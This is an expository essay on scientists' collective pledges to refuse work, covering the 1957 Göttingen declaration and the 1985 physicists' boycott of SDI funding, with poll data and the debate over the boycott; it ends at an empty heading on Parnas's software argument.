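# Scientists' Pledges to Refuse Work: From the Star Wars Boycott to Autonomous Weapons and AI Labs

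## What is a collective refusal pledge, and how could one work?

A collective refusal pledge is a public promise by many individuals not to do a stated kind of work or take money for it. Scientists and engineers have mostly made such promises about weapons. In 1957, eighteen West German nuclear scientists declared that they would not help to make atomic bombs. From 1985, thousands of physicists promised to take no money from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Reagan's missile defence programme, nicknamed Star Wars. In 2018, AI researchers promised not to work on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack human targets without a person making the decision. Staff at AI companies could make similar promises to refuse certain projects or to leave.

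### What a pledge commits people to

A petition is a signed request that someone else act, and it commits the signers to nothing. Google employees signed one in 2018, when they asked the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to analyse drone footage. People sometimes choose a petition because a pledge is too risky for them. Pierre Hohenberg, a physicist at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, gave this reason in *Science and the Military*, a 1988 issue of the American anti-war science magazine *Science for the People*. A professor could refuse SDI money by not applying for a grant, but staff at government and industry laboratories mostly had no grants to apply for, and promising not to do the work was the same as telling the boss they wanted to quit. So about 2,100 of them signed a petition to Congress instead.

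Strikers also withhold labour collectively, but they stop all their work, including the parts they don't object to, and return when they get a settlement. Pledgers keep doing everything except the work they have refused, and they ask for nothing in return. People who have never worked for the organisation involved can also sign a pledge.

A company's own policy differs from a pledge because management writes it and can withdraw it, and it covers employees who disagree with it. An employer cannot cancel a promise that its staff have made in their own names, though the staff can break it.

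In 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an SDI advisory panel that paid him $1,000 a day. He conceded that his own decision would not stop the programme, but said there would be no programme if everyone who knew it could not provide a trustworthy shield made the same decision. A collective pledge tries to get those people to refuse together.

Most pledges on record are unconditional. In 1987, Science for the People reported, American biologists began circulating a promise "not to engage knowingly in research and teaching" that would further chemical and biological weapons, which bound signers as soon as they signed. A conditional pledge to refuse work or resign takes effect only if a stated condition is met. One type of condition is an event trigger, which depends on what the employer does. For example, an engineer might promise to resign if her company signs a contract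 to supply lethal autonomous weapons. Another is a participation threshold, which depends on how many others have signed. The engineer might promise to refuse such work once 500 colleagues have made the same promise. A pledge can also use both types of condition.

### Four routes to an effect

The most obvious way for a pledge to work is by withholding scarce labour, so that the job goes slowly or badly without the signers. The effect depends on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the refused work equally well and equally soon. James Ionson, who directed the SDI office that funded university research, dismissed the physicists' refusal by saying that two second-rate scientists were as good as one first-rate one. Showing him wrong would require evidence of unfilled posts, missed deadlines or visibly poorer work, and some reason to blame them on the refusal rather than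 on money or the difficulty of the problem.

Italy offers an example of what such evidence might look like. In 1941 Edoardo Amaldi and the rest of Enrico Fermi's old group in Rome stopped nuclear research because they feared being asked to work on weapons, and Amaldi kept his distance from military work throughout the Cold War. Nuti (2011), in *Italy's Nuclear Choices*, concludes that this left any military research to second-rate scientists. In 1952 the army let an amateur named Ubaldo Loschi use its facility on the beach at Nettuno, near Rome, where he tried and failed to produce a thermonuclear explosion with electromagnetic waves. The United States still stationed nuclear weapons in Italy, including 30 Jupiter missiles. Amaldi's group had published no pledge, so the case is evidence about withheld labour in general.

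A pledge can also work by informing outsiders. Voters and legislators cannot judge a weapons programme for themselves, but they may learn something from experts' refusal to work on it. A refusal ought to persuade people more than a petition does, because the signer gives something up. David Wright, one of the organisers of the SDI pledge, remembered a man in Philadelphia who told him that the scientists' refusal of the money had convinced him. By the same logic, a signature from someone who would never have been offered the money should count for little more than a signature on a petition. Legislators who changed their votes and cited the pledge would be evidence that a pledge had worked this way, as would opinion polls that moved after it. Speeches by politicians who already opposed the programme are much weaker evidence, since they would have quoted whatever was available.

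A pledge can hurt an employer even if withholding labour does not impede the refused work. The employer may lose recruits to a competitor, get bad publicity and lose weeks of management time. A government may lose votes. The evidence for this effect would be a concession, with internal documents or at least close timing to connect it to the pledge. How long the concession lasts also matters, because an employer who gives way to end a row can take the concession back when the row is over.

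A pledge's slowest effect is on what the signers and their profession later consider acceptable. Andy Ruina, a Cornell engineering professor, thought the value of the SDI boycott lay in "advertising the idea that scientists can refuse to work on things", and Leonard Minsky, who ran one of the two groups distributing the 1987 pledge against chemical and biological weapons, said the boycott's success had inspired them. Such imitation is evidence of this effect, but better evidence would be signers who turned down a real and attractive offer years later, or newcomers who refused work that their predecessors had accepted without a thought. Signers already disapproved of the work, though, so they might have refused it later even if they had never signed.

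### The Göttingen declaration of 1957

In 1954 West Germany renounced the right to produce atomic weapons, but not the right to own them or use another country's (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2025). Franz Josef Strauss, who became defence minister in October 1956, wanted tactical atomic weapons for the new West German army, and he informally let the physicists who advised the government see that he would like national ones as well. In November 1956 a group of these physicists wrote to him and to the minister for atomic affairs, saying that none of them would work on such weapons and that they could not stay silent if the government meant to make or acquire them. Strauss met them in January 1957, berated them and threatened them with the law on treason. He told them that the government did not want a national bomb but did want a nuclear-armed European NATO. After the meeting, some of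 the physicists thought they had done enough.

At a press conference on 5 April, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer described tactical atomic weapons as "nothing more than the development of the artillery", in the English version given in Kuoppamäki's *50 Years of Anti-Nuke* (2007). The physicists were furious. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker drafted a statement, and on 12 April Otto Hahn, the co-discoverer of nuclear fission, had it telephoned to the press. Eighteen men had signed it, including Werner Heisenberg, Max Born and Max von Laue.

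Most of the text is explanation, and the pledge itself is one sentence. In the translation published as the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, the signers say that a single tactical bomb has an effect similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb, that a hydrogen bomb could make an area the size of the Ruhr uninhabitable, and that they know of no technical means of protecting a large population. They grant that fear of the hydrogen bomb is helping to keep the peace, but think it unreliable in the long run. They claim no competence to advise the great powers, but believe that a small country like West Germany protects itself best by voluntarily doing without nuclear weapons of every kind. In the pledge, Bopp, Born and colleagues (1957), in *Göttingen Declaration, April 12, 1957*, write that "none of the undersigned would be ready in any way to take part in" making, testing or using atomic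 weapons. They then call for the peaceful use of atomic energy and promise to keep working on it.

The declaration combined an expert statement, a petition and a pledge. The pledge was unconditional, but the government had not asked the signers to build anything. Weizsäcker and two other signers soon felt obliged to explain this and to say that they had been thinking of what might come later.

Adenauer first replied that a country's decision to do without atomic weapons had nothing to do with scientific knowledge. His reply was poorly received. Lorenz (2011), in *Protest der Physiker*, the closest study of the affair, counts at least fifteen of the largest daily newspapers with editorial comment by 18 April. Most of it was favourable to the physicists, including some from papers that normally backed the government. With a federal election five months away, Adenauer changed course and invited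 a delegation to the chancellery on 17 April. Heisenberg declined to go. The five who went heard Adenauer speak for 45 minutes, then two generals used a world map to explain the military balance. During a break an official walked each physicist round the garden. Finally Adenauer asked for a joint statement, and his press chief, Felix von Eckardt, had a draft ready.

The physicists got some changes, but the outcome favored Adenauer. Both sides called for general, controlled disarmament. The government said it would not produce its own atomic weapons and therefore had no reason to approach German scientists about developing them. The claim that West Germany would be safest without atomic weapons was dropped. Eckardt told reporters that the Bundeswehr would get no atomic weapons for the next eighteen to twenty-four months, but Lorenz points out that no decision was due in that period anyway.

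The governing Christian Democrats also found a physicist to support them. Pascual Jordan, who had worked out quantum mechanics with Born and Heisenberg in the 1920s, wrote a pamphlet arguing that physicists were on average less qualified to judge security policy than a citizen who read the newspaper. The pamphlet had a print run of 100,000. The party gave him a promising place on its list for parliament, where he sat for four years without making a speech. As his case shows, a government can answer a pledge that relies on expert opinion by finding one expert who agrees with it, without refuting the other eighteen.

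### Did the protest kill the programme?

In a 1988 article in Science for the People, Steve Nadis called Göttingen the closest precedent for the SDI boycott. In his account, the eighteen refused to join a "government-proposed atomic bomb project", and the protest "completely killed the program".

The first half is doubtful. Adenauer had publicly proposed equipping the Bundeswehr with tactical weapons, and making bombs was at most a private ambition. Kollert (2000) argues that Adenauer and Strauss did want West Germany to be able to produce atomic weapons. But neither the public plan nor the private one ended in April 1957.

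Adenauer went to Washington soon after the declaration to press for nuclear arms for the Bundeswehr. By that summer, according to an archive note at the University of Maryland, British and American diplomats were uneasy about Franco-German plans to develop advanced weapons together. In September the Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies won 50.2 per cent of the vote. France, Italy and West Germany signed a protocol on 25 November that covered "military applications of atomic energy", and in April 1958 they agreed to build an isotope separation plant at Pierrelatte in France; both dates come from *Europe, France and nuclear deterrence*. Charles de Gaulle ended the scheme after he returned to power in 1958. On 25 March 1958 the Bundestag had resolved to equip the Bundeswehr with "the most modern weapons", and by 1963 it had launchers for American nuclear warheads, which neither country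 could fire without the other's consent. Lorenz thinks this was close to what Adenauer and Strauss had wanted all along.

The German Physical Society makes a milder claim in *Physik und Verantwortung* (2007), a press release for the declaration's fiftieth anniversary. It credits the debate that followed the declaration with contributing substantially to the government's retreat and to Germany's not becoming a nuclear power. Lorenz rejects this too, calling such claims a clear exaggeration. He finds that the signers influenced government policy for a few months at most, if at all, and argues that West Germany stayed without a bomb because its allies would not let it have one. Gerzhoy's *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* develops the American part of that argument, contending that between 1954 and 1969 security guarantees were not enough to hold Bonn back, and that Washington may have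 needed to threaten to abandon its ally as well. A review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, summarizes the finding as restraint that came only from American coercion and assurances. Scholars disagree about how well American pressure worked and about whether Bonn ever really meant to build a bomb. Still, the protocol of November 1957 is hard to reconcile with the claim that eighteen physicists had settled the matter in April.

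The signers were content with the outcome. They had a public assurance that nobody would ask their institutes to work on bombs, which had some value to them because they had heard Strauss talk over wine. But the assurance mostly repeated the promise of 1954, and it still allowed production abroad with French help. West Germany never set up its own bomb project, so the signers never had to refuse any work, and nobody knows how many of the eighteen would have kept their pledge.

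The signers' choice of which work to refuse was also convenient for them. Otto Haxel, one of the eighteen, had said in 1952 that every uranium power station was inevitably a factory for nuclear explosive, and that no government would forgo the plutonium in a crisis. By that reasoning, the reactor work the eighteen promised to continue would have given the government much of what it needed for a bomb. Lorenz suspects some professional self-interest, since the signers wanted the public to think well of their field.

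The declaration was more effective at putting political pressure on the government. Adenauer was so worried about the election that he suggested his cabinet accept, for the time being, the opposition's demand to keep nuclear launchers out of the country. His fear passed as he steered the campaign towards other subjects and most voters worried more about the Soviet Union than about atomic weapons.

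The longest-lasting effects were on the scientists and the public. The University of Göttingen's *The “Göttingen Manifesto”* treats the declaration as the signal for the movement against "nuclear death" that spread across West Germany in 1958. In October 1959 a group drawn almost entirely from the eighteen founded the Federation of German Scientists to think about the consequences of research. But Weizsäcker failed twice to get the eighteen behind another statement, first on civil defence in 1958 and then on security policy in 1961. Born signed the 1958 movement's appeal. Hahn, who was president of the Max Planck Society, refused because the Social Democrats were visibly involved and he feared this would damage the Society's reputation.

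## What did physicists pledge in 1985, and how did the boycott spread?

On 23 March 1983, President Reagan proposed in a television speech that the United States look for a defence against nuclear missiles. According to Physics Today, he had added the idea to the speech largely on his own, with some prompting from the physicist Edward Teller. For a generation the country had relied on deterrence, expecting that the Soviet Union would not attack for fear of a devastating reply. Reagan wanted to stop the missiles themselves, and his proposal led to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI).

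Nobody yet knew how to build such a defence, so SDI began as research into lasers, particle beams and homing projectiles, many of which would have to work from satellites. Mandel (1986) explained in *Star Wars*, an article for Dartmouth College's alumni magazine, why planners wanted several layers of defence. A missile is easiest to spot just after launch, and a hit at that stage destroys all its warheads. Once the warheads separate, the defence has to pick them out from decoys. By the summer of 1985 the plan was to spend $26 billion over five years, according to Physics Today's *Star Wars and the debate among physicists*.

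### How SDIO recruited universities

The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), the Pentagon office that ran the programme, wanted universities to take part. In 1984 it set up a branch for innovative science and technology, which James Ionson directed for four years. Some of the research it paid for had no obvious connection with missiles. Charles's *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* gives the example of J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell, who used SDI money to study how to grow semiconductor crystals.

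In the spring of 1985 Ionson's branch began a recruiting drive that brought in about 3,000 inquiries. Its briefing document for applicants called the academic response "immediate and overwhelming". In March Ionson told a meeting of university researchers that their participation would add "prestige and credibility" to SDI and "influence the Congress to be more generous in funding the program". A year later, in an interview with the journal Science quoted in Science for the People, he said, "This office is trying to sell something to Congress," and explained that a grant to "this fellow at MIT" gave him something real to sell.

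MIT's president, Paul Gray, objected publicly in early June 1985. He called the recruiting a "manipulative effort to garner implicit institutional endorsement", which troubled him more because the public debate about SDI was unresolved. "This university will not be so used," he said. But he did not turn the money away, and MIT left each professor to decide about the grants. A few days earlier MIT's provost, Francis Low, had written in the student newspaper that academic freedom protected both professors who took public positions and those who chose to do SDI research, as long as the contracts did not restrict publication or access.

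David Mermin, a physicist at Cornell, thought every application for SDI money would convey to Congress that scientists endorsed the programme, no matter what disclaimers their universities issued. If he was right, a professor who opposed SDI had a reason to refuse its money even for growing crystals.

### Two petitions become one

Lisbeth Gronlund was a graduate student in physics at Cornell, and David Wright was a postdoctoral researcher who had written his thesis there under Mermin. Wright had started reading about nuclear weapons in 1981, after seeing a documentary about the Manhattan Project. *Arms Control Experts Blend Idealism and Technical Know-How* (1999), a Physics Today profile of the couple, attributes their decision to act to the government's recruiting of university researchers. They drafted a petition, which Gronlund summed up as "We're explicitly rejecting the SDI money". Their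 campaign began in May 1985, before Gray's speech, and by mid-June they were circulating a text among the faculty, as Physics Today reported the next month.

Cornell was a good place to start because Hans Bethe, Kurt Gottfried and Robert Wilson had already given its physics department a reputation for speaking out on military policy. At the University of Illinois, John Kogut and Michael Weissman were circulating a similar document. The two pairs soon heard about each other and worked together.

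Some of SDI's opponents at Cornell had first wanted to ban the research from campus. Joseph Ballantyne, the university's vice-president for research, told Physics Today he believed they had backed off because a political test for research would be an administrative nightmare and a dangerous precedent. Cornell instead required anyone who applied for SDI money to state in writing that the university did not permit classified research and that sponsors could not use Cornell's name in publicity. At Tufts, the faculty voted to ask the administration to refuse SDI proposals, and the university's president opposed them. A personal pledge avoided most of this argument because colleagues who wanted the money could still take it, although some of them resented the pressure.

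### What the signers promised

Gronlund and Wright's text of June 1985 focused on scientists' labour. They wrote that SDI and its political acceptance "depend crucially on the participation of individual scientists and engineers", and that refusing SDI money was a step towards halting the programme. The national version put more emphasis on persuasion. The American Physical Society (APS), the main professional body for American physicists, has published an abridged text of the national version.

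The signers begin by calling SDI "ill conceived and dangerous", a judgement that is partly technical and partly political. Eight computer scientists at Berkeley, including Richard Karp and Manuel Blum, gave their reasons for both parts in a local variant, the *Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*. They argued that no defence reliable enough to protect the American population from a Soviet first strike was feasible in the foreseeable future. They also argued that a less capable defence would do harm, because it would encourage both sides to build more offensive missiles and compete in missile defence, and would make arms control harder to negotiate. Computer scientists had some special authority on the technical claim, since any such defence would depend on an enormous computer program, but they were no better placed than many other people to predict how the Soviet government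 would react, which the political claim required.

The next part of the national text is a reply to Ionson. The signers say that researchers who took part would "lend their institution's name to a program of dubious scientific validity" and make it look legitimate just when its managers wanted prestigious universities to help win over Congress. Not everyone signed this part. Weissman and Kogut wrote in an April 1986 letter to Physics Today that only some campuses, not including Illinois, had used the paragraphs about universities. They considered the paragraphs on the dangers of SDI and the refusal to take part to be the key ones.

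Signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". The promise not to solicit mattered because SDIO was citing applications, as well as the research it funded, as evidence of the programme's value, so even a professor whose application failed would have helped the programme. The promise not to accept funds covered money that a signer had not asked for.

The promise only restricts funding, though, so a signer could study lasers on a National Science Foundation grant even if the results turned out to be useful for missile defence. It is also unconditional and has no end date. In the slightly different Berkeley version, signers refused support from SDIO by name, which arguably left them free to take missile defence money from another agency.

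The signers finish by hoping "to persuade the public and Congress" to withdraw their support. Philip Anderson, a Nobel laureate at Princeton, also wanted the public to hear that scientists did not think SDI would work, according to The Press's *Scientists vow to spurn 'star wars'* (1985). APS's *Interface with the Public*, an ethics discussion of the pledge, points out that physicists who only wanted to refuse the money could have done so silently. Because the signers announced their refusal, they had to consider that an outsider might take a signature as a professional opinion about missile defence when the signer had only meant to express a political view.

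*Discursive Choices*, Rebecca Slayton's study of the boycott's language, examines how the organisers crossed the boundary between scientific and political talk. Slayton argues that their choices of language helped them challenge the way universities did military research, while the identities they shaped for themselves still fitted existing institutions. Earlier research on how experts address the public had treated a way of communicating as either helping speakers or constraining them, but Slayton argues that in the boycott it did both at once.

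Just before the promise, the signers describe themselves "as working scientists and engineers". This gave them a standing that other opponents of Reagan's policy lacked, but it also encouraged readers to judge their claims by what scientists could actually know. Sheldon Glashow, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, thought the idea of a foolproof defence offended physicists' scientific judgement more than their morals. He himself objected on several grounds, giving Star Wars a "D" for being, among other things, a danger to peace, bad for American science, and "dumb and damned expensive".

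### How many people signed?

The pledge spread fastest in physics departments. By the end of September 1985, about 200 people at Illinois had signed, including 53 of the 73 physics faculty. In early October, *A Commendable Stand*, an editorial in Harvard's student newspaper, The Harvard Crimson, reported that the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses and that a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them. At Princeton, 42 of 56 faculty and senior researchers in physics had signed, as had 25 of 42 mathematicians, but only a third of Harvard's physicists had done so.

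By the winter, about 2,400 professors and 1,700 graduate students at more than 100 universities had signed. At a press conference in Washington on 13 May 1986, the organisers announced that the count had reached 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students, according to Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize*. In September, Optics News gave the total as more than 6,500 scientists, including 57 per cent of the professors in the country's top 20 physics departments, in an item later reprinted in Optics & Photonics News' *30, 20 and 10 Years Ago in OPN*. The Christian Science Monitor reported nearly 7,000 signers in October, according to an extract published with the Berkeley statement. By 1988 the figures usually given were about 7,000 in the United States and 12,000 worldwide.

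These counts are more consistent than they look. The September figure of 6,500 "scientists" combines the professors and graduate students counted in May, so about 43 per cent of the 6,500 were students. Another count from 1986 has 3,850 faculty and 2,850 students, but it includes senior researchers with the faculty and junior researchers with the students. Gronlund and Wright's profile has about 7,200 signatures, which is close to the Monitor's figure and may include people who signed later.

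Science for the People was mistaken when it wrote in 1988 that the signers included a majority of "the top 59 physics departments". Wright had announced that majorities had signed in 59 departments from a list of "research departments" that the organisers drew up themselves.

The worldwide figure of 12,000 may overstate the number of people who pledged to refuse anything, because it may include signatures on petitions that only opposed space weapons. In Canada, 750 science and engineering faculty had signed a national petition by the autumn of 1985, and separate petitions had collected 450 names at the University of Toronto and 650 at McMaster. Physics Today described these as petitions against space weapons and did not mention a promise to refuse money. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, also kept a list of scientists who opposed SDI. By May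 1985 it had about 1,000 names, including 54 Nobel laureates, but these scientists had not promised to refuse anything.

Most of the American signatures came within a year. The organisers gained roughly 2,400 between the winter and May 1986, and perhaps 500 more by October. The campaign seems to have levelled off even sooner in the leading departments. In November 1985, 56 per cent of the faculty in 14 top physics departments had signed, and the later figure for the top 20 was 57 per cent. The growth in between must have come mainly from students and other departments. At Dartmouth, for instance, 65 per cent of the physics and chemistry professors had signed by May 1986. Brown, Fleagle and colleagues, atmospheric scientists at the University of Washington, published their own version of the pledge.

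Engineers were harder to win over. The petition was less successful among them at Illinois than at Cornell, and even at Cornell the head of electrical engineering estimated that between a fifth and a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest in SDI contracts. Those who had worked mostly on microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams, which were closer to what SDIO needed than most of physics. Simon Worden, an assistant to SDIO's director, told Physics Today that only a small percentage of the technical and engineering communities had signed, and that very little SDI research was basic research anyway. His first claim is plausible, since the United States had far more engineers than physics professors, but he seems to have offered no count.

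Signing could also cost researchers funding. Elliott Lieb, who taught physics and mathematics at Princeton, expected that refusing the money would probably hurt individual researchers. Peter Meyers, an assistant professor there, said that other research money was getting tight and that the military was "where the money is these days". Signers also risked losing other grants. At a Senate hearing in July 1985, Donald Hicks, the under-secretary of defence responsible for research, said he was not particularly interested in seeing the department's money go to people who were outspoken against its aims, "even for basic research". This gave physicists who already had Pentagon grants a reason not to sign, even if they refused SDI money.

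### Why laboratory scientists wrote to Congress instead

For scientists in government and industrial laboratories, keeping a pledge could mean leaving their jobs, not just forgoing a grant, so they wrote a letter to Congress instead. Anderson, Backus and colleagues (1986) began circulating it on 12 March 1986. Five of the fourteen sponsors had Nobel Prizes. John Backus had invented the programming language Fortran, Kenneth Thompson had co-written the Unix operating system, and J. Carson Mark had once led the design of new nuclear weapons at Los Alamos. Only people who worked, or had worked, at an industrial or government laboratory could sign. The sponsors also promised to do all they could to stop anyone, in the press or elsewhere, from describing the signers' views beyond the actual text of the letter, which would have reassured people whose employers had SDI contracts.

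The letter's signers complained that the administration had given the "erroneous impression" of nearly unanimous support for SDI among scientists. They did not believe that it could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete" in the foreseeable future. They argued that a partial defence would escalate the arms race and endanger arms-control treaties, while leaving the country still dependent on deterrence. They also asked whether the United States could spare so many scientists and engineers when it faced economic competition from abroad.

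They asked Congress only to limit SDI to "a scale appropriate to exploratory research" while it compared SDI's costs and benefits with those of other strategies. Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Laboratories, one of the sponsors, said the aim was to "hold SDI to what the Administration says it is—a research program".

Philip Anderson signed both the pledge and the letter. As a professor at Princeton, he could refuse SDI money, and his retirement from Bell Laboratories qualified him to sponsor the letter. A younger colleague still working at Bell could safely have signed only one of the two.

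### Were the signers typical of physicists?

A petition's signature count leaves out opponents, as well as supporters who are busy or worried about their grants. To get round this, the Union of Concerned Scientists, which was campaigning against SDI, hired a polling firm, Peter D. Hart Research Associates. Hart's interviewers telephoned 549 physicists chosen at random from the 1985 APS membership directory and spoke to each for about 25 minutes. The Union published the results in March 1986.

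The physicists called SDI a step in the wrong direction by 54 to 29 per cent. More of them approved than disapproved of the Trident submarine, the cruise missile and the Stealth bomber, so they were not against weapons in general. They were almost evenly split on Reagan's general performance, with 47 per cent approving and 50 per cent disapproving. Opposition to SDI was strongest among those who said they knew most about it. Two-thirds thought SDI was unlikely to be able to protect the whole population, and 83 per cent agreed that the Russians could develop effective countermeasures. But more agreed than disagreed that a defence could probably protect hardened military targets such as missile silos.

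Their opposition depended on the stage of the work.

| | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying SDI systems | 23% | 62% |
| Testing SDI systems | 43% | 49% |
| Basic laboratory research on SDI | 77% | 21% |

In a random sample of this size, each percentage could be off by about four points by chance, so the physicists may have been evenly split on testing. The other two results are too lopsided to be due to chance. They are awkward for the boycott, because basic research was what Ionson was offering to universities and what the signers were refusing to do with his money. Physicists could want the research done and refuse to be associated with it without contradicting themselves. But the results suggest that many physicists who disliked SDI would have preferred the laboratory scientists' letter, which asked Congress to keep the exploratory research, to a promise to refuse all the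 money.

Professors in the top 20 departments were probably more hostile to SDI than the average physicist. Fifty-seven per cent of them signed the pledge, slightly more than the 54 per cent of all physicists who told Hart that SDI was a step in the wrong direction. Not every opponent would publicly promise to refuse SDI money, so the share of opponents in those departments must have been higher than 57 per cent.

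William Shurcliff, a retired Harvard physicist, ran a very different poll that spring. He wrote to all 1,505 members of the National Academy of Sciences living in the United States, and 530 replied. Of these, 461 were against SDI and 20 were for it. But Shurcliff had told them in his first sentence that he considered SDI "doomed to failure", and had made clear that he meant to use the results to persuade Congress to cut it back. He had used a similar survey against the supersonic airliner 17 years earlier. Victoria Sackett, an editor at the magazine Public Opinion, said she would never publish such a poll. She said Shurcliff's known bias, his plans for the results and the self-selected respondents would all skew the answers, though it was hard to say in which direction.

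His poll shows that at least 31 per cent of the members he wrote to opposed SDI, even if everyone who didn't reply supported it. The Union of Concerned Scientists had established a higher minimum a year earlier, when its list included about 700 Academy members. Neither number shows how many members supported SDI.

The apparent strength of the opposition depended heavily on how people counted it. A committee of scientists who supported SDI had about 90 signers in May 1986, against 6,500 for the pledge, a ratio of about 70 to one. The ratio was 23 to one among Shurcliff's respondents and a little under two to one in Hart's random sample. Hart's ratio is the most reliable of the three, and it means that the signers held the majority view in their profession, but a large minority disagreed.

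Most Americans, unlike the boycotting physicists, thought a Star Wars system could work. In a CBS News and New York Times poll in January 1985, 62 per cent said it could and 23 per cent said it could not. In November, after the pledge had reached dozens of campuses, the figures were 58 and 27 per cent.

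## What was said against the boycott, and what did its supporters reply?

### Pressure from colleagues

Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer at MIT, was deeply concerned about SDI's goals but did not want colleagues to press each other to refuse its money. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom* (1987), he granted that most people were now asking their colleagues to take a political position, rather than the university itself, as they might have in the 1960s. He thought this informal pressure did harm too. Academics rightly let their peers' opinions of their research influence them, he argued, but if the same peers also judged "what cause is just", a scientist might drop a good project for reasons unrelated to its merit.

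Philip Siekevitz, a cell biologist, replied in *SDI Threatens More Than Academic Freedom* that Ruina had left out the pressure from the other side. He argued that SDI money was itself the result of politics in the administration and Congress, so scientists could resist it and tell other scientists why. He agreed that organised resistance was bad for academic life, but thought this mattered little compared with an arms race that might obliterate the universities.

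That last argument is too broad, because it would justify almost any pressure on colleagues. Someone who believed that SDI made nuclear war less likely could use it to press them to take the money. Siekevitz's point about funding is better, and the biologist Jonathan King gave an example from MIT in Science for the People. His department voted against seeking Navy money for a biotechnology course. At a second meeting, the chairman warned that the administration would look unfavourably on a refusal and that the department's budget would suffer, and the department reversed its vote.

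It is hard to tell how much pressure the boycott put on scientists. Joseph Ballantyne, Cornell's vice-president for research, told Physics Today that he saw no real threat to those who wanted to do SDI work. But a vice-president might not see such pressure. An untenured physicist whose senior colleagues had mostly signed could reasonably have worried about refusing to sign. Even so, Ruina's objection would have been much stronger against the campus ban that some Cornell critics first wanted.

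### The threat to critics' grants

Signers had more to fear from the Pentagon. In the spring of 1986, the journal Science asked Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research, about a remark he had made to senators on funding outspoken critics. Asked whether he really meant that only people who agreed with the department's policies should get its money, he replied, "Absolutely." He added that critics were "free to keep their mouths shut" and that he was free not to pay them, according to Physics Today's *Pentagon's R&D chief blasts science critics of DOD policies* (1986). He was most annoyed with computer scientists who relied on Pentagon grants and doubted that anyone could write SDI's software. But he also said that no regulation covered the matter, and that he would probably not block a critic whose work was vital.

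Senator William Proxmire called for Hicks's resignation. Sidney Drell, president of the APS, found the idea of a loyalty test for basic research chilling, especially as the Pentagon controlled about three-quarters of federal research and development. In June 1986 Hicks retreated, writing to Science that the department applied no political "litmus tests" and that his reluctance to subsidise its critics was "a personal view". Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, defended Hicks's right to hold it. Hicks soon announced that he would leave that summer, but he had also lost a turf battle and failed to get a job he wanted, so the row may not have been the reason.

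David Parnas, who had publicly quit an SDI computing panel, was the kind of computer scientist Hicks had complained about. He expected to lose all his military contracts at once. "Surprisingly, I did not," he said in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), an interview with Peace Magazine. His case is only mildly reassuring, because cutting off a famous critic would have made the newspapers, whereas an official could have turned down an unknown physicist's proposal without giving the real reason. Hicks also helped Siekevitz's argument, since the official in charge of the money had said openly that he wanted it to go to people who shared his views.

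### Refusing to look into a question

John Hughes, a journalist and former assistant secretary of state under Reagan, criticised the boycott in *Against research?*, a September 1985 column in The Christian Science Monitor. He could understand a scientist refusing on grounds of conscience to build a "killer weapon", but he found it tortuous to refuse mere research into a non-nuclear defence. Nobody knew whether SDI would work, he wrote, and a later president would decide whether to deploy it. He argued that a system that stopped most missiles might be worth having even if it missed some. He compared Soviet objections to payroll robbers' complaints about armoured trucks.

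The signers pledged to refuse one sponsor's money, which did not stop anyone from investigating a subject. Hughes's armoured-truck analogy also does not address their worry that the Soviet Union would answer a defence by building more missiles. But he was right that the pledge made no exception for exploratory work, and most physicists in the Hart poll wanted the basic research done. His objection had little force against the laboratory scientists, whose letter asked Congress to keep the research at an exploratory scale.

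Michael Nolan dissented from The Harvard Crimson's editorial in favour of the boycott. In *A Disquieting Refusal*, he reminded the physicists that they were "scientists and not policymakers" and argued that democracy would become weak if every technical elite refused to cooperate with elected leaders. This objection would be serious if the signers had a monopoly on some essential skill and used it to veto a decision, but they had no such monopoly. Congress could still vote for SDI, and anyone else could take the money. Voters are entitled to decide what the government funds, but in peacetime they are not entitled to a particular professor's work.

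Nolan also wondered why members of a profession that had put a man on the moon were backing down from a challenge. Advocates of missile defence were still using this comparison years later. Bowyer (2002) replies in *“Star Wars” Revisited* that the moon programme had to overcome nature, while a missile defence has to beat an intelligent enemy who is trying to defeat it.

### Politics presented as expertise

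Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative campaigner, thought the scientists who attacked SDI were hiding their politics behind jargon. In *The Politics of Some Scientists*, she wrote that SDI was "not a scientific debate at all", because the United States could build whatever it decided to build. But her reason is itself a claim about what engineers can do, and determination alone doesn't make it true.

Some scientists publicly supported SDI. Frederick Seitz of Rockefeller University was acting chairman of their committee, the Science and Engineering Committee for a Secure World. About half of its roughly 90 members were physicists, including John Wheeler, a leading theorist of gravity, and Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos. In a statement to a Senate subcommittee, reported by Physics Today, the committee called it "unscientific and unwise to hastily oppose" SDI so early in its development.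 It also said that a defence against nuclear attack made "good moral sense", a claim to which Schlafly's charge applies as much as to anything in the pledge.

The committee's existence embarrassed John Kogut, one of the pledge's organisers at Illinois, who had told Physics Today that the scientific case against SDI was so compelling that few physicists would be eager to argue publicly for space-based defences. The committee was small, but several of its members had long experience of nuclear weapons.

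Whether SDI's critics were speaking as scientists depended on which version of SDI they meant. Jay Orear, a Cornell physicist, distinguished two versions in a letter printed in Physics Today's *APS and SDI* (1986). One was the shield Reagan kept describing, which would make nuclear weapons obsolete. Orear said any competent physicist knew this was impossible while the Soviet Union stayed in the arms race, and called it a "scientific hoax". The other was a limited defence like those Presidents Johnson and Nixon had proposed. Orear wanted the APS to warn the public about the first. In January 1986 its council instead voted for a committee to consider whether to make any statement.

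Simon Worden of SDIO complained that physicists persistently misunderstood the programme, which he said sought a better way to deter war, not a "perfect defense". That fairly described what many SDI officials wanted. But physicists could hardly be blamed for responding to the president's version of SDI, and Sheldon Glashow was right that the dispute over that version was more about scientific judgement than morals. The signers' predictions about the arms race are more open to the charge of being political.

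### Parnas's case against the software

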